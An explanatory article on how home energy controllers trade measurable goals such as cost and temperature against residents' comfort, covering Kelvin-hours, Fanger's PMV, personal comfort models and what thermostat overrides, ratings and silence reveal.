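# How home controllers trade measurable goals against comfort and other satisfaction they cannot verify

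## What a home controller can and cannot measure

A home controller is a program that decides, every few minutes, what the heating, hot water or appliances in a house do. It descends from the thermostat. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (Ruddick, 2026) traces the thermostat to the seventeenth century, when Cornelis Drebbel built an egg incubator whose lid opened by itself when the air inside grew too warm. Much home heating still works in a similar way, with a switch holding the temperature that somebody sets. Controllers now have more to do because heat pumps and electric cars have moved heating and transport onto the electricity supply, and some households can buy electricity at a price that changes by the hour. For them, the bill depends on when the heating runs as well as how much, and a program can keep track of the timing more easily than a resident can.

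A home controller needs a definition of a good result. It can measure energy, money and air temperature, but it cannot measure satisfaction, meaning how content the residents are with the conditions and service in their home, because there is no instrument for it. Designers therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that cannot be measured. The usual proxy for comfort is temperature.

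### One house and one control step

One example is a house with a heat pump, a thermometer in the living room, an hourly electricity price and two residents who come and go. Its controller acts every 15 minutes. *Should Belgians Install an Advanced Energy Management System in Their Electrified Dwelling?* (Ruddick, Coosemans and colleagues, 2026) uses the same time step in its simulated homes, and also varies the acceptable temperatures according to whether the household is at home, asleep or out.

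Suppose it is 16:00 on a winter weekday. The thermometer reads 19 °C, both residents are due back at 18:00, and electricity costs €0.15 per kilowatt-hour until 17:00 and €0.30 after that. The controller uses this information to set the heat pump's power. Running the pump at 2 kilowatts for the next quarter of an hour uses half a kilowatt-hour and costs 7.5 cents, compared with 15 cents after 17:00. The room warms by a few tenths of a degree, and some of the heat escapes through the walls before anyone is home. At 16:15 the controller reads the meter and thermometer again and chooses the next setting. When the residents come home at 18:00, they may find the house pleasant, stuffy or still chilly by the window, but the controller receives no reading of their comfort.

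What it does have is a comfort band, the range of indoor temperatures that counts as acceptable at a given time: say 21 to 25 °C from 18:00, and something wider while the house is empty. To put a number on departures from the band, Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, use the Kelvin-hour (Kh), which is one degree outside the band for one hour. For each step the sum is

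Kh = max(0, L − T, T − U) × Δt

where T is the indoor temperature, L and U are the lower and upper ends of the band, and Δt is the length of the step in hours. If the room sits at 20 °C for the first half hour after the residents return, the account shows 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 Kh. One hour at two degrees too cold and two hours at one degree too cold both come to 2 Kh, so the unit captures depth and duration together, which a plain count of violations would not. It remains a record of temperature. Somebody who has just run home from the station may not notice half a Kelvin-hour at all.

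### Objectives, constraints and weights

Ruddick explains the vocabulary of optimisation with the example of charging an electric car. At 20:00 the owner wants 2 kilowatt-hours in the battery by midnight. Electricity costs €0.10 per kilowatt-hour until 22:00 and €0.05 afterwards, and the charger delivers at most 1 kilowatt. The objective is the quantity to minimise (or, in other problems, maximise), which here is the cost. The constraints are conditions that any plan must meet, with no credit for doing better than required. Here, the plan must deliver 2 kilowatt-hours by midnight without exceeding 1 kilowatt. The best plan is to wait until 22:00 and charge at full power for two hours, which costs €0.10. Simple arithmetic can confirm this answer, which doesn't depend on how the owner feels.

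Heating is harder to reduce to measurable goals. A designer can make the comfort band a constraint and minimise the cost inside it, or treat discomfort as a second objective beside cost. The second approach needs a weight, which sets how much of one objective is worth one unit of the other. At a weight of €1 per Kelvin-hour, half a Kelvin-hour of cold at 18:00 counts for as much as 50 cents on the bill. Although the meter can measure the cost, no instrument in the house can measure what the weight should be.

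### How the controller picks an action

Model predictive control (MPC) is control by repeated planning. It needs a model of the building, and the simplest one in Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, treats the heated space as a single store of heat:

C × dT/dt = (T_out − T) / R + Q

Here C is the heat that the space takes up per degree, R is the walls' resistance to heat loss, T_out is the outdoor temperature, and Q is the heat arriving from the heat pump, the sun and the people inside. With a weather forecast and the coming prices, the program can calculate how a heating plan for the next several hours would affect the temperature and the bill, and search for the plan with the best score. It then carries out only the first step, reads the thermometer again and makes a new plan. Replanning makes the method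 usable in a real house, where somebody may open a window or come home early. At 16:00 the plan might be to heat at high power until 17:00 and then rely on stored heat through the expensive hours. If the room has warmed less than predicted by 16:15, the program will plan a longer heating period.

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses trial and error instead of planning. After each action, the program receives a reward, which is a number computed by a formula the designer wrote, and training adjusts the program to maximize the total reward over the whole sequence of actions. The program can therefore learn to spend money on heating at 16:00 so that the room is warm at 18:00. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the controller observes to what it does. A resident could read a policy such as "Run at full power when the price is below €0.20 and the room is below 22 °C", but most learned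 policies are neural networks that nobody can read. RL does not need a physical model of the house, but Ruddick points out that the trial and error may take years of poor operation, so designers normally start training in a simulated house or reuse what a program has learned elsewhere.

The difference between MPC and RL matters less to residents than it appears to, because both methods optimize the number that the designer supplies. If that number includes Kelvin-hours, an MPC controller plans to keep them low and an RL controller learns to do so. Neither can measure the residents' contentment, for which Kelvin-hours are a proxy.

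### What a meter can settle

The electricity bill is a useful comparison because it is complicated but verifiable. In the Belgian contract that Ruddick and colleagues use, the supplier adds 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to the hourly market price, then 6 per cent tax. Transport, distribution and other charges add 7.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. At a market price of 10 cents, a kilowatt-hour from the grid costs about 18.7 cents. The resident also pays a fixed yearly fee and a charge of €3.66 per kilowatt on the highest quarter-hour of each month, with a minimum of 2.5 kilowatts. A resident may find this baffling, but two people with the same meter data and contract will arrive at the same total unless one of them makes a mistake, which the other can find.

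An energy bill shows what a household paid but not what it got for the money, as Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026) explain in *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, a review of research on how residents live with their heating. The same low meter reading may come from an efficient house, from residents who choose to heat only one room, or from a family sitting in the cold because it cannot afford more heat.

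### Why satisfaction resists verification

A thermometer reading cannot establish that a person is comfortable. An ordinary thermostat reads air temperature, but how warm a person feels also depends on the temperature of the surrounding surfaces, air movement, humidity, clothing and activity. Engineers have formulas that combine these six factors into a predicted comfort score. A perfectly calibrated thermometer can show 21 °C while a person beside a big window is cold. Korus-Du and colleagues distinguish a sensor's reading, a model's prediction and a person's own judgement. These can agree, but none of them can replace another. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues come close to treating the thermometer as sufficient when they call comfort "a measurable outcome of plant behaviour", the plant being the heating and ventilation equipment. Equipment surely affects comfort, but their evidence is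 a survey of people in two Norwegian buildings, so it rests on what those people reported.

More sensors would help a controller estimate residents' satisfaction more closely, but they cannot measure it directly because it is private. Korus-Du and colleagues define thermal comfort as an individual's subjective evaluation, which shifts with age, health, mood, memory and expectations. Two residents on the same sofa can differ in comfort, and the controller cannot directly measure how comfortable either one is. Engineering standards for indoor climate give reference conditions but do not specify whose preference should govern a shared home.

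Residents can report how they feel, but their reports are noisy and rare. *Human-in-the-loop* (2025) models this noise with a simulated occupant whose comfort function is hidden from the controller. The controller learns only which of two conditions the occupant prefers, and the answers contain random error. In the home trial described in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), the residents filed three discomfort forms in 30 days, a period of nearly 3,000 quarter-hours. They filed the last two when the room was at 18 °C, the temperature they had given as their preference. A manual change to the thermostat is also a kind of report, but the same change can express discomfort, a compromise between residents or worry about the bill.

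Forms like those last two raise a further difficulty, because no later event shows whether a report was right. The stated preference may have been wrong, the person may have been in a bad mood that evening, or the room may have been draughty, and nothing that happens the next day shows which. By contrast, a weather forecast can be checked the next morning, and a disputed bill can be checked against the meter. People who train AI models make the same distinction. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, separates rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches, from learned scores for open-ended helpfulness, which mostly has no such check. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers an intermediate case, in which failing a check is evidence of an error but passing it does not certify success. A thermometer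 is arguably a one-sided check. A reading of twelve degrees in an occupied living room is good evidence that something is wrong, but a reading of 21.5 degrees does not show whether anybody is content.

A controller can change the satisfaction it is trying to measure. Repeated exposure shapes what people expect of a room, and Korus-Du and colleagues describe how central heating helped to make steady, even warmth seem normal. A controller that holds 22 °C all winter may in the same way make 20 °C feel cold by spring, whereas a thermometer's reading does not depend on how warm the room used to be. Residents who believe they can adjust the heating may also accept a room more readily, even before any adjustment has changed the temperature, while a control that is slow or hard to understand can deepen their dissatisfaction. If the program does not respond to complaints, residents may stop sending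 them, and the record will then look much as it would if the house had become comfortable.

### What must not be traded

Some measurable risks in the home do not belong in the trade-off between comfort and money. These include dangerous cold, frozen pipes, and the growth of bacteria such as *Legionella* in lukewarm water. Sensors can measure the temperatures that affect all three. Residents may reasonably accept a cool evening to save two euros, but no saving on the bill justifies a burst pipe or an infection. Giving these harms a finite weight is the wrong approach, because the controller would then accept them if the electricity price rose high enough.

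Designers can protect health with a separate rule that overrides the optimisation. In the homes studied by Ruddick and colleagues, if the water tank falls below 55 °C, a figure from hot-water standards, the heater runs at full power for the next 15 minutes, whatever the controller had planned. Residents' contentment cannot serve as the safeguard. A resident who keeps the heating off to save money may never complain, and age or illness can weaken the body's defences against cold, so a room that suits most people may not protect its occupant.

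### The same problem outside heating

A cleaning robot can log the area it has covered, the minutes it took and the charge left in its battery. It does not log whether the floor is clean enough for the people who live there, or whether the cleaning was worth the noise during a phone call. A sensor also keeps it from driving off the stairs, a rule it cannot trade against its other goals.

Designers of appliance schedulers, which move washing and other chores to hours when electricity is cheap, can include satisfaction in their calculations without observing it. *Multiobjective Model Predictive Control for Residential Demand Response Management Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) computes cost from price and power consumption, but assumes a formula for dissatisfaction: the delay between the requested and actual start times, raised to a power of at least one and multiplied by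 a discomfort weight. A five-hour delay may bother nobody if the dishwasher was loaded at bedtime, whereas someone waiting for a clean shirt will mind half an hour. The formula can accommodate both cases if somebody supplies the right weights, which no meter can provide.

A designer who cannot verify satisfaction must still decide how the program will handle it. The controller can treat satisfaction as a goal, trying to increase a proxy for it and trading that proxy against money at a weight somebody chose. It can treat satisfaction as a limit, keeping the proxy within bounds while lowering the bill. Or it can ask the residents when the readings leave the answer unclear, which takes their time and produces another report that nobody can check.

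## Turning comfort into a number

Once a home has a comfort band, the controller's designer still has to decide how to score temperatures outside it. Suppose the lower limit is 21 °C from 18:00 to 23:00. The room is at 20 °C for four of those hours on Monday and at 17 °C for one hour on Tuesday, and is warm enough for the rest of both evenings. Three common scores rank these evenings differently.

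| Score | Monday: 4 hours at 1 K below | Tuesday: 1 hour at 4 K below | Worse evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time outside the band | 80% | 20% | Monday |
| Kelvin-hours | 4 × 1 = 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 | Neither |
| Squared deviation × hours | 4 × 1² = 4 | 1 × 4² = 16 | Tuesday |

The choice of discomfort score affects what the controller does. If the score is the share of time outside the band, a controller that has already let the room fall below the band to 20 °C can save more money by letting it fall to 15 °C, with no added penalty. Shi and Jones prefer Kelvin-hours for this reason. Squared deviation strongly discourages deep cold but barely penalises small departures. Ten hours at a tenth of a degree below the band add up to 1 Kelvin-hour but only 0.1 on the squared score, so a controller that minimises the squared score will tend to leave the room slightly too cool for long stretches.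 The standard form of MPC that Shi and Jones describe plans with a squared penalty, but engineers often report results in Kelvin-hours, so a controller can do well on the score it optimises and less well on the one reported.

No calculation can show whether Monday or Tuesday was worse for the residents. The band also has a hard edge, so 20.9 °C counts as a failure and 21 °C as a complete success. In *Designing a generalised reward for Building Energy Management Reinforcement Learning agents*, Mulero Martínez, Arregi Goikolea and colleagues suggest that a smooth comfort function would be more realistic and might also make training easier. They would leave comfort out of the score when nobody is home. The best-known attempt to derive the shape of such a function starts from the physics of the human body.

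### Fanger's predicted mean vote

The Danish engineer P. O. Fanger published the predicted mean vote (PMV) in 1970. It estimates the average rating a large group of people would give for how warm they feel, on a seven-point scale: cold (−3), cool (−2), slightly cool (−1), neutral (0), slightly warm (+1), warm (+2) and hot (+3). Its inputs are the six factors named earlier: the room's air temperature, surface temperature, air speed and humidity, and the person's clothing and activity.

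From these inputs the model calculates a heat balance:

PMV = (0.303 × e^(−0.036 M) + 0.028) × L

M is the body's heat production in watts per square metre of skin. L is the heat the body produces minus the heat it would lose to the room if its skin temperature and sweating were at comfortable levels. For someone sitting quietly, M is about 70 and the bracket is 0.052. If that person would lose 20 watts per square metre more than they produce, L is −20 and the PMV is about −1, or slightly cool.

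A second formula converts the average vote into a predicted percentage of dissatisfied people (PPD). Fanger counted as dissatisfied anyone who voted −2 or lower, or +2 or higher. The resulting curve is

PPD = 100 − 95 × e^(−0.03353 PMV⁴ − 0.2179 PMV²)

The predicted percentage of people dissatisfied is 5 per cent at a predicted mean vote (PMV) of 0, about 26 per cent at −1 or +1, and about 77 per cent at −2 or +2. It never reaches zero, because some people in a large group will be too warm or too cold in any room.

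An ordinary home thermostat measures at most two of the six PMV inputs, air temperature and humidity. A designer can set the other four to constants, for example by assuming a seated person in typical indoor clothing. The PMV then changes only with air temperature and humidity, so it adds little to the temperature reading.

### Testing the predictions against people's votes

Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV*, tested the PMV model on the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II, a collection of field studies. Of its 107,583 records, 56,771 include both a person's vote and enough measurements to calculate a PMV. The prediction matched the vote's category 34 per cent of the time, and the average error was about one point on the seven-point scale. In homes the prediction matched only 25 per cent of the time, possibly because residents can change their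 clothes or open a window more freely than office workers can. Predictions of "cold" were right 7 per cent of the time, which is worse than choosing among the seven answers at random.

A more damaging comparison is with a rule that always predicts "neutral". People voted "neutral" 23,035 times in the same data, so this rule would have been right for 41 per cent of votes. Cheung and colleagues also built a model that uses only air temperature, which they offer as evidence that a simple model can match a complicated one. It treats everything from 18 to 30 °C as neutral and was right for 43 per cent of votes. That is only two percentage points better than always predicting "neutral", so the model's accuracy owes more to how often people feel neutral than to air temperature.

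Fanger designed the PMV for groups, not individuals, so Cheung and colleagues also compared it with group averages. When the prediction moved by one point, the average vote moved by only 0.41. The model exaggerates how cold or hot people feel, so a controller that follows it will use energy to correct discomfort that many residents do not have. Errors in the estimates of clothing and activity may explain part of the mismatch, but the researchers could not separate these from faults in the formula. A home controller's estimates will usually be worse than a field researcher's.

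The predicted percentage of dissatisfied people (PPD) was no more accurate. In conditions that the model rated neutral, about a quarter of votes were "unacceptable", while the model predicted that 5 per cent of people would be dissatisfied. In conditions it rated cool or cold, about three quarters of votes were "acceptable". Acceptability is not quite the same as satisfaction, so the comparison is approximate. When the researchers used people's actual votes on how warm they felt instead of the PMV, the PPD curve was accurate to within 8 percentage points for votes between slightly cool and slightly warm. Most of the error therefore comes from predicting how warm people feel. ASHRAE removed the PPD from its comfort standard in 2017.

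A second large test supports the same conclusion. *Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models* used 41,977 records from a Chinese database and found hit rates of 41.2 per cent in air-conditioned buildings and 31.9 per cent in buildings with no heating or cooling running.

### Adaptive and personal models

The adaptive comfort model replaces the heat balance with the weather. Its premise is that people adjust their clothing and expectations to the season, so the temperature they find neutral follows the temperature outside. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give one version:

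T_n = 0.31 × T_rm + 17.8

T_n is the neutral indoor temperature and T_rm is a running average of the outdoor temperature, both in °C. When the running average is 10 °C, the neutral temperature is 20.9 °C, and when it is 20 °C, the neutral temperature is 24 °C. The model is easy to use because a home controller can get the outdoor temperature from a weather service. However, engineering standards recommend it mainly for naturally ventilated buildings, so it is less useful for a house with a heat pump running in January. The neutral temperature is also an average over many people.

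A personal comfort model learns from one person. The resident repeatedly answers a short question, usually whether they would prefer to be cooler, warmer or as they are, while sensors record conditions in the room and sometimes the resident's heart rate. A program then learns which readings go with which answers. Early results looked promising. *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints* (2019) cites an earlier model, based on 33 people, that was right 70.1 per cent of the time, against 56.1 per cent for the PMV on the same data. *Humans-as-a-sensor for buildings* (2020) collected 4,378 smartwatch surveys from 30 people, and its best model predicted thermal preference with 64 per cent accuracy. The literature review in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) puts the advantage of personal models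 over the PMV at more than 30 to 50 per cent.

The PMV is easy to beat, however. In *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models*, Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues (2026) used six months of data from 20 people in Singapore and four weeks of data from 72 people they followed themselves, using a smartwatch to ask each person's preference seven times a day. On the Singapore data, the median accuracy was 74 per cent for personal models and 51 per cent for the PMV, a relative improvement of 45 per cent, in line with the earlier claims. Yet always predicting a person's most common answer, without any sensor data, scored 70 per cent. On the newer data, personal models scored 78 per cent and predicting the most common answer scored 75 per cent.

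A personal model can be highly accurate and still miss the answers a controller most needs to predict, which are requests for a warmer or cooler room. One Singapore participant answered "no change" 225 times out of 231, and that person's model reached 97 per cent accuracy while missing all six requests for a change.

Hirsch and colleagues therefore also calculated macro F1, a balanced score from 0 to 1 that gives the three possible answers equal weight however rare they are. Personal models scored 0.51 on the Singapore data, compared with 0.39 for random guesses in proportion to each person's usual answers. On the newer data they scored 0.41 and again did best. So they seem to learn something about the individual, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the balanced score counts an answer that never occurs in the test data as a failure.

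Getting enough data is a serious obstacle. Researchers often cite 60 answers per person as enough, because that was the average point at which accuracy first stopped improving in an earlier study. Hirsch and colleagues found no such levelling off, even for the participants with the most data. The main limit is the number of rare answers. Their participants gave 110 usable answers on average, but only about seven of the rarest kind. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs ten examples of the rarest answer for each input, so a model with five inputs would need 50. The home trial described earlier collected three discomfort forms in 30 days, and at that rate collecting 50 would take about 500 days.

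Cohort models are meant to avoid the wait by using data from similar people, identified through a questionnaire or a few early votes. Hirsch and colleagues tried to replicate a study that had reported gains from this approach, but they found no gains on the balanced score. Every cohort model scored below 0.33, the score for guessing randomly among the three answers. When they grouped the Singapore participants by life satisfaction, plain accuracy was higher if they deliberately put people in the wrong group. They also found that the original study's program had accidentally used each record's row number as an input, which could have revealed the season. They could not establish whether this had affected the published results.

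### How steady one person's votes are

If a resident gives different answers under the same conditions, no model can predict all of them. Suppose somebody sits in the same chair, in the same clothes, at 20 °C on ten evenings, and asks for more warmth on three. Any model that receives identical readings each evening can do no better than predict "no change" every time, which gives it an accuracy of 70 per cent.

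Researchers know little about how low this ceiling is in practice. Schakib-Ekbatan, Lechner and Schweiker (2019), in *Reliability of an Item Set Assessing Indoor Climate in Offices*, note that studies of the reliability of comfort questionnaires are scarce. They analyzed 4,502 questionnaires from 46 German office buildings, plus laboratory answers from 61 people, and found that people mostly answered related questions consistently on the same occasion. Someone who does so could still give different answers on another day in an identical room.

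*The uncertainty of subjective thermal comfort measurement* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports three climate-chamber experiments in which the standard error of the average comfort vote was at most 3 per cent of the scale's length once there were more than 40 votes. If the votes are independent, a standard error of 3 per cent at 40 votes corresponds to a standard deviation of about 19 per cent for single votes, or 1.1 points on the scale from −3 to +3. This is only a rough guide to how much one resident's votes vary, because it combines differences between people with changes in the same person.

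Laboratory work suggests some reasons why people can vote differently at the same temperature. *Human thermal perception and time of day* describes experiments from the early 1970s in which 1,600 people each spent three hours in a chamber at a set temperature and humidity, voting every half hour. They felt cooler as the session went on, but afternoon and evening groups did not differ. In *Perception of Thermal Comfort during Skin Cooling and Heating*, people wore a suit with water running through it. They reported the least discomfort at 30 and 33 °C while the water was warming, and at 36 and 39 °C while it was cooling. The median votes did not differ significantly across three trials, although individual votes could have changed in opposite directions without moving the median. Wearing a water-filled suit is very different from sitting in a living room, but the result is a reason to doubt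 that a single temperature reading, without the hours before it, can determine a vote.

### One resident, and the case for a simple band

If a PPD of 5 per cent is accurate, the manager of an office with 200 workers can expect about ten of them to be dissatisfied. The figure is of little use to someone who lives alone, because it does not show whether that person belongs to the 5 per cent. In *The colours of comfort*, Gauthier et al. (2020) collected 5,567 surveys from 258 people over 8 to 21 months and sorted the participants into four types of voter. Their estimates of person-centred thermal zones ranged from 21.5 to 26.6 °C. If two residents come from opposite ends of such a range, a controller that aims for the average may leave both uncomfortable.

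A simple comfort band does not solve this problem, but it is easier to check and adjust than a more elaborate score. Anyone with the temperature log can recalculate the Kelvin-hours and get the same answer, whereas people checking a PMV may disagree about how warmly the resident was dressed. Residents can also set the band themselves. A person who feels cold at 21 °C can raise the lower limit to 22 °C, but few people would know how to correct a clothing value or retrain a personal model.

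The missing sensors may also matter less than they seem to. In Hirsch and colleagues' data, temperature correlated most strongly with thermal preference, at 0.45, compared with −0.20 for humidity and 0.02 for heart rate. But temperature still accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in people's answers. A resident who sets the limit at 21 °C could spend every evening under a blanket without ever changing the setting, and the log would still show zero Kelvin-hours.

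## What overrides, ratings and silence reveal

Some uncomfortable residents, rather than reach for a blanket, turn up the thermostat, give a low rating in a survey or ring the company that runs the service. Engineers call a manual change to the controller's setting an override. A controller can record all of these actions, as well as the evenings when nobody does anything, but each has several possible causes.

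| Behaviour | What the controller observes | What it may infer | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The new setting, its time, size and direction | The resident disliked the old setting | Leaving for work, habit, a dispute between residents, a heater that never reaches its setting |
| Rating | A score, or an answer such as "warmer" | How the resident felt when answering | Mood, faulty memory, the way somebody described the event |
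| Complaint | A form, call or message | Something bothered the resident enough to report it | The bill, or resentment at losing control |
| Silence | Nothing | The resident is somewhat more likely to be content | Absence, sleep, a confusing device, thrift, a lit stove, resignation |

### How much a silent evening is worth

Bayes' rule gives the strength of each inference. Suppose that half of all residents are dissatisfied, and that on a given evening 30 per cent of the dissatisfied and 5 per cent of the satisfied override the controller. Out of 1,000 residents, 150 dissatisfied and 25 satisfied people override, so 86 per cent of those who override are dissatisfied. The other 825 are silent, and 350 of them are dissatisfied:

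P(dissatisfied | silent) = (0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.35 / 0.825 ≈ 0.42

An override therefore raises the estimated chance that a person is discontented from 50 to 86 per cent, while silence lowers it only to 42 per cent. A controller that treats silence as contentment would be wrong about 350 of these 825 silent people.

Repeated silence is weaker evidence of satisfaction when some dissatisfied residents never override. If satisfaction stays the same and every dissatisfied resident has an independent 30 per cent chance of overriding each evening, ten silent evenings bring the estimate of dissatisfaction below 5 per cent. If half of the dissatisfied residents instead override on 60 per cent of evenings and the other half never touch the thermostat, the average on any one evening is still 30 per cent, but the estimate after ten silent evenings is 46 per cent. Nearly all the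 dissatisfied residents who are still silent by then are people who never override, so more evenings of data will not identify them.

### Overrides during demand response events

Much of the field evidence on overrides comes from demand response events, periods in which households cut or shift their electricity use at the request of a utility or grid operator. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran, Gunay and colleagues, 2021) analysed 6,389 connected thermostats in North America in the summer of 2019. The events targeted air conditioners, and typically began at about 3 p.m. and lasted three hours. Residents overrode the thermostat 12.9 per cent of the time, and the grid lost a similar share of the expected power reduction.

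How often a household normally changed its thermostat was among the strongest influences on the override rate, along with outdoor temperature, the length of the event and earlier experience of such events. This suggests that some people are consistently more ready to override than others, as in the example of residents who never act. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, which covers about 5,000 American households, also identifies previous overrides as a factor. Silence is therefore better evidence of contentment when it comes from someone who adjusts the thermostat every day than from someone who never does.

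Override rates vary too much between programmes for a designer to rely on a rate from another programme. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* reports that users overrode 35 per cent of events, in data volunteered by owners of ecobee smart thermostats. More fundamentally, an overall rate does not show how many of the people who overrode were dissatisfied. If half of residents are dissatisfied, a rate of 13 per cent could mean that 26 per cent of the dissatisfied residents override and none of the satisfied ones do. It could also mean that 13 per cent of each group override, in which case an override carries no information about satisfaction. Distinguishing between these cases requires a separate measure of satisfaction, such as a survey, which has its own errors.

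The timing of overrides gives some reason to think that discomfort matters. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* fitted a model to data from 27,764 thermostats and found that residents made a 2 °F (1.1 °C) correction after about 30 minutes on average, but an 8 °F (4.4 °C) correction after only about 15. Habit alone would not obviously explain why larger corrections come sooner. *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications*, a dissertation from Northeastern University, concludes that routine and the gradual build-up of discomfort both play important parts. A controller that uses only the temperature at the moment of an override would not account for either.

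### What a simulation adds

Kaspar, Nweye and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of occupant thermostat preferences and override behavior on residential demand response*, estimated how overrides affect a controller's results. They used thermostat data from 701 Quebec homes to fit curves for the chance that a resident would change the setting in the next hour, given the indoor temperature and the time of day. They then simulated ten homes through a Montreal winter, with a learned controller running each heat pump. During 25 demand response events of three or four hours, the programme lowered the thermostat setting by about 1.1 °C.

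Control cut the homes' electricity use during events by 22 per cent when the simulated residents could not override it and by 17 per cent when they could. Overrides changed consumption by less than 1 per cent in some homes and by as much as 34 per cent in others. A designer who leaves overrides out of a simulation will probably promise the grid operator a larger reduction than the homes can deliver.

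Events took up about 4 per cent of the simulated time but contained 21 per cent of the overrides, partly because the simulated residents were designed to respond mainly to temperature. Real residents also override the thermostat for reasons unrelated to comfort. Kaspar and colleagues point out that they may turn it down by hand as they leave for work or a holiday because that is easier than changing the programme.

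Counting overrides can also exaggerate the number of problems. In one simulated home, the temperature fell below 16 °C, and the resident raised the setting several times, eventually to 22 °C. The room took about five more hours to reach 22 °C. A controller that scored each change separately would have recorded several complaints about one cold spell.

### When residents override their own schedules

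People sometimes override choices they made themselves. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two field experiments with 1,385 volunteer households in California. Randomly chosen households received a free smart thermostat, the others kept their existing one, and the researchers followed energy use for 18 months. Engineering estimates predicted savings of 1.3 per cent for electricity and 4.0 per cent for gas. In one of the main estimates, electricity use fell by 0.09 per cent and gas use rose by 1.70 per cent, and the researchers found no statistically significant effect on either.

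The thermostat records suggest that overrides were the reason. On average, the scheduled temperatures followed official efficiency advice, but households overrode them about 1.7 times a day, usually with a less efficient setting. When the researchers compared the control group only with households that chose efficient settings, they reproduced the predicted savings. They caution against reading this as cause and effect, because the households' own behaviour determined which of them were compared.

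Brandon and colleagues treat the overrides as a failure to use the technology as its designers intended. A designer concerned with comfort could treat them as corrections to schedules that were too cold in winter or too warm in summer. Which interpretation is right cannot be determined from energy and thermostat data. The household chose both the schedule and the override, and the two may conflict because one resident wrote the schedule and another was cold, or because the same person was more optimistic when planning the week.

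Where overrides are frequent, each one is also weaker evidence of dissatisfaction. Suppose dissatisfied residents override on 60 per cent of evenings and satisfied ones on 40 per cent. If half of residents are dissatisfied, a single override raises the estimated probability that a resident is dissatisfied only from 50 to 60 per cent.

### Discomfort without an override

A small study in Alaska recorded discomfort that thermostat data alone would not have shown. In *Assessing thermal comfort and participation in residential demand flexibility programs*, Nambiar, Schiavon and colleagues (2025) followed three homes in Cordova from November 2023 to April 2024. They scheduled 60 events on winter evenings, each lasting one to three hours, and lowered the heat pump's setting by 0.56 to 3.3 °C. They told residents to override the change whenever they needed to, measured temperature and energy use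 every minute, and texted residents short comfort surveys.

During some of the three-hour events, residents lit a wood stove or switched on a space heater and left the thermostat alone. The heat pump used less electricity than it did in comparable two-hour events that residents had overridden. A controller monitoring only the heat pump and its settings would have recorded those evenings as successes. Nambiar and colleagues identified these cases by looking for a rise in room temperature while the setting was low. A controller with a thermometer could make the same check, but it would not detect residents keeping warm with a jumper or a hot-water bottle.

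In the surveys, residents who wanted the room warmer or cooler also said whether they would adjust the thermostat, wait or do nothing. Residents said they wanted more warmth across a wide range of indoor temperatures, but they chose to adjust the thermostat only when the room was below about 18.3 °C. A controller that relied on overrides would therefore have missed the milder discomfort in these homes.

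Even the temperature a resident sets may not be the one they want. In one of the three homes, the median setting was 23 °C while the median indoor temperature was 19 °C. The resident may have wanted 23 °C, or may have learned that a high setting was the only way to get 19 °C from that heat pump. If a controller treated the setting as a preference and was then used in a house with a stronger heater, it could make the room too hot.

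A controller that monitors a home only during a demand response event can miss discomfort that comes later. On a very cold day in Cordova, the temperature drop from one event lasted almost an hour after the event ended. *Understanding patterns of thermostat overrides after demand response events* notes that most research covers overrides during events, and instead examines how people use the thermostat around those events.

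The Alaskan study covered only three homes, so it cannot establish how common any of this behaviour is. It does show that a resident can be dissatisfied without adjusting the thermostat, so a lack of adjustments does not prove comfort.

### Ratings and complaints

Ratings let residents report a preference directly, for example by answering "warmer", whereas turning up the thermostat only changes a number. But Nambiar and colleagues argue that a survey after the whole programme is a poor measure, because conditions change during an event and people's recollection may be biased. They avoided this problem by texting residents, but received only 30 answers in a whole winter, all from adults, although some parents had worried about how the events would affect their children. The paper also reports neutral answers as both 8 of the 30 and 51 per cent, so their true share is uncertain.

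Averaging a household's ratings can hide one person's discomfort. *EnergyBridge* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated test for home energy controllers in which a language model plays the residents. After each event, every simulated resident gives a score from 1 to 5, and the household's score is the average. A household whose two residents give scores of 5 and 1 therefore gets the same score as one where both give a 3.

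People may rate the description of an event as well as the event itself. Wu and colleagues kept the heating and appliance plan the same and changed only what the simulated residents knew about it. The residents approved 77.1 per cent of plans beforehand when the explanation was written for their household, and 37.1 per cent when it was generic. Wu and colleagues checked the simulation's approval rates for three controllers against the judgements of 584 people, but those people were also playing assigned residents. None of them were rating a room they were in, so the size of the effect in real homes is unknown.

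Complaints require more effort than ratings, so they probably come from people with stronger feelings, but they are harder to connect with a particular condition in the room. A resident who writes "this system is useless" may be cold, may have had a high bill, or may have been unable to find the right menu. Complaints can also be rare even when residents have agreed to report discomfort, as in the home trial described earlier.

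### The Colorado lockout

On 30 August 2022, the electricity company Xcel Energy stopped members of its AC Rewards programme in Colorado from changing their thermostats. The programme paid customers $100 for joining and $25 a year to let Xcel adjust their air conditioning on hot days. Members could normally override Xcel's settings, but not during an "energy emergency" (Washington Examiner, *Power company restricts Denver customers' thermostats over 'energy emergency'*, 2022). According to Boston 25 News, this was the first lockout in the programme's six years.

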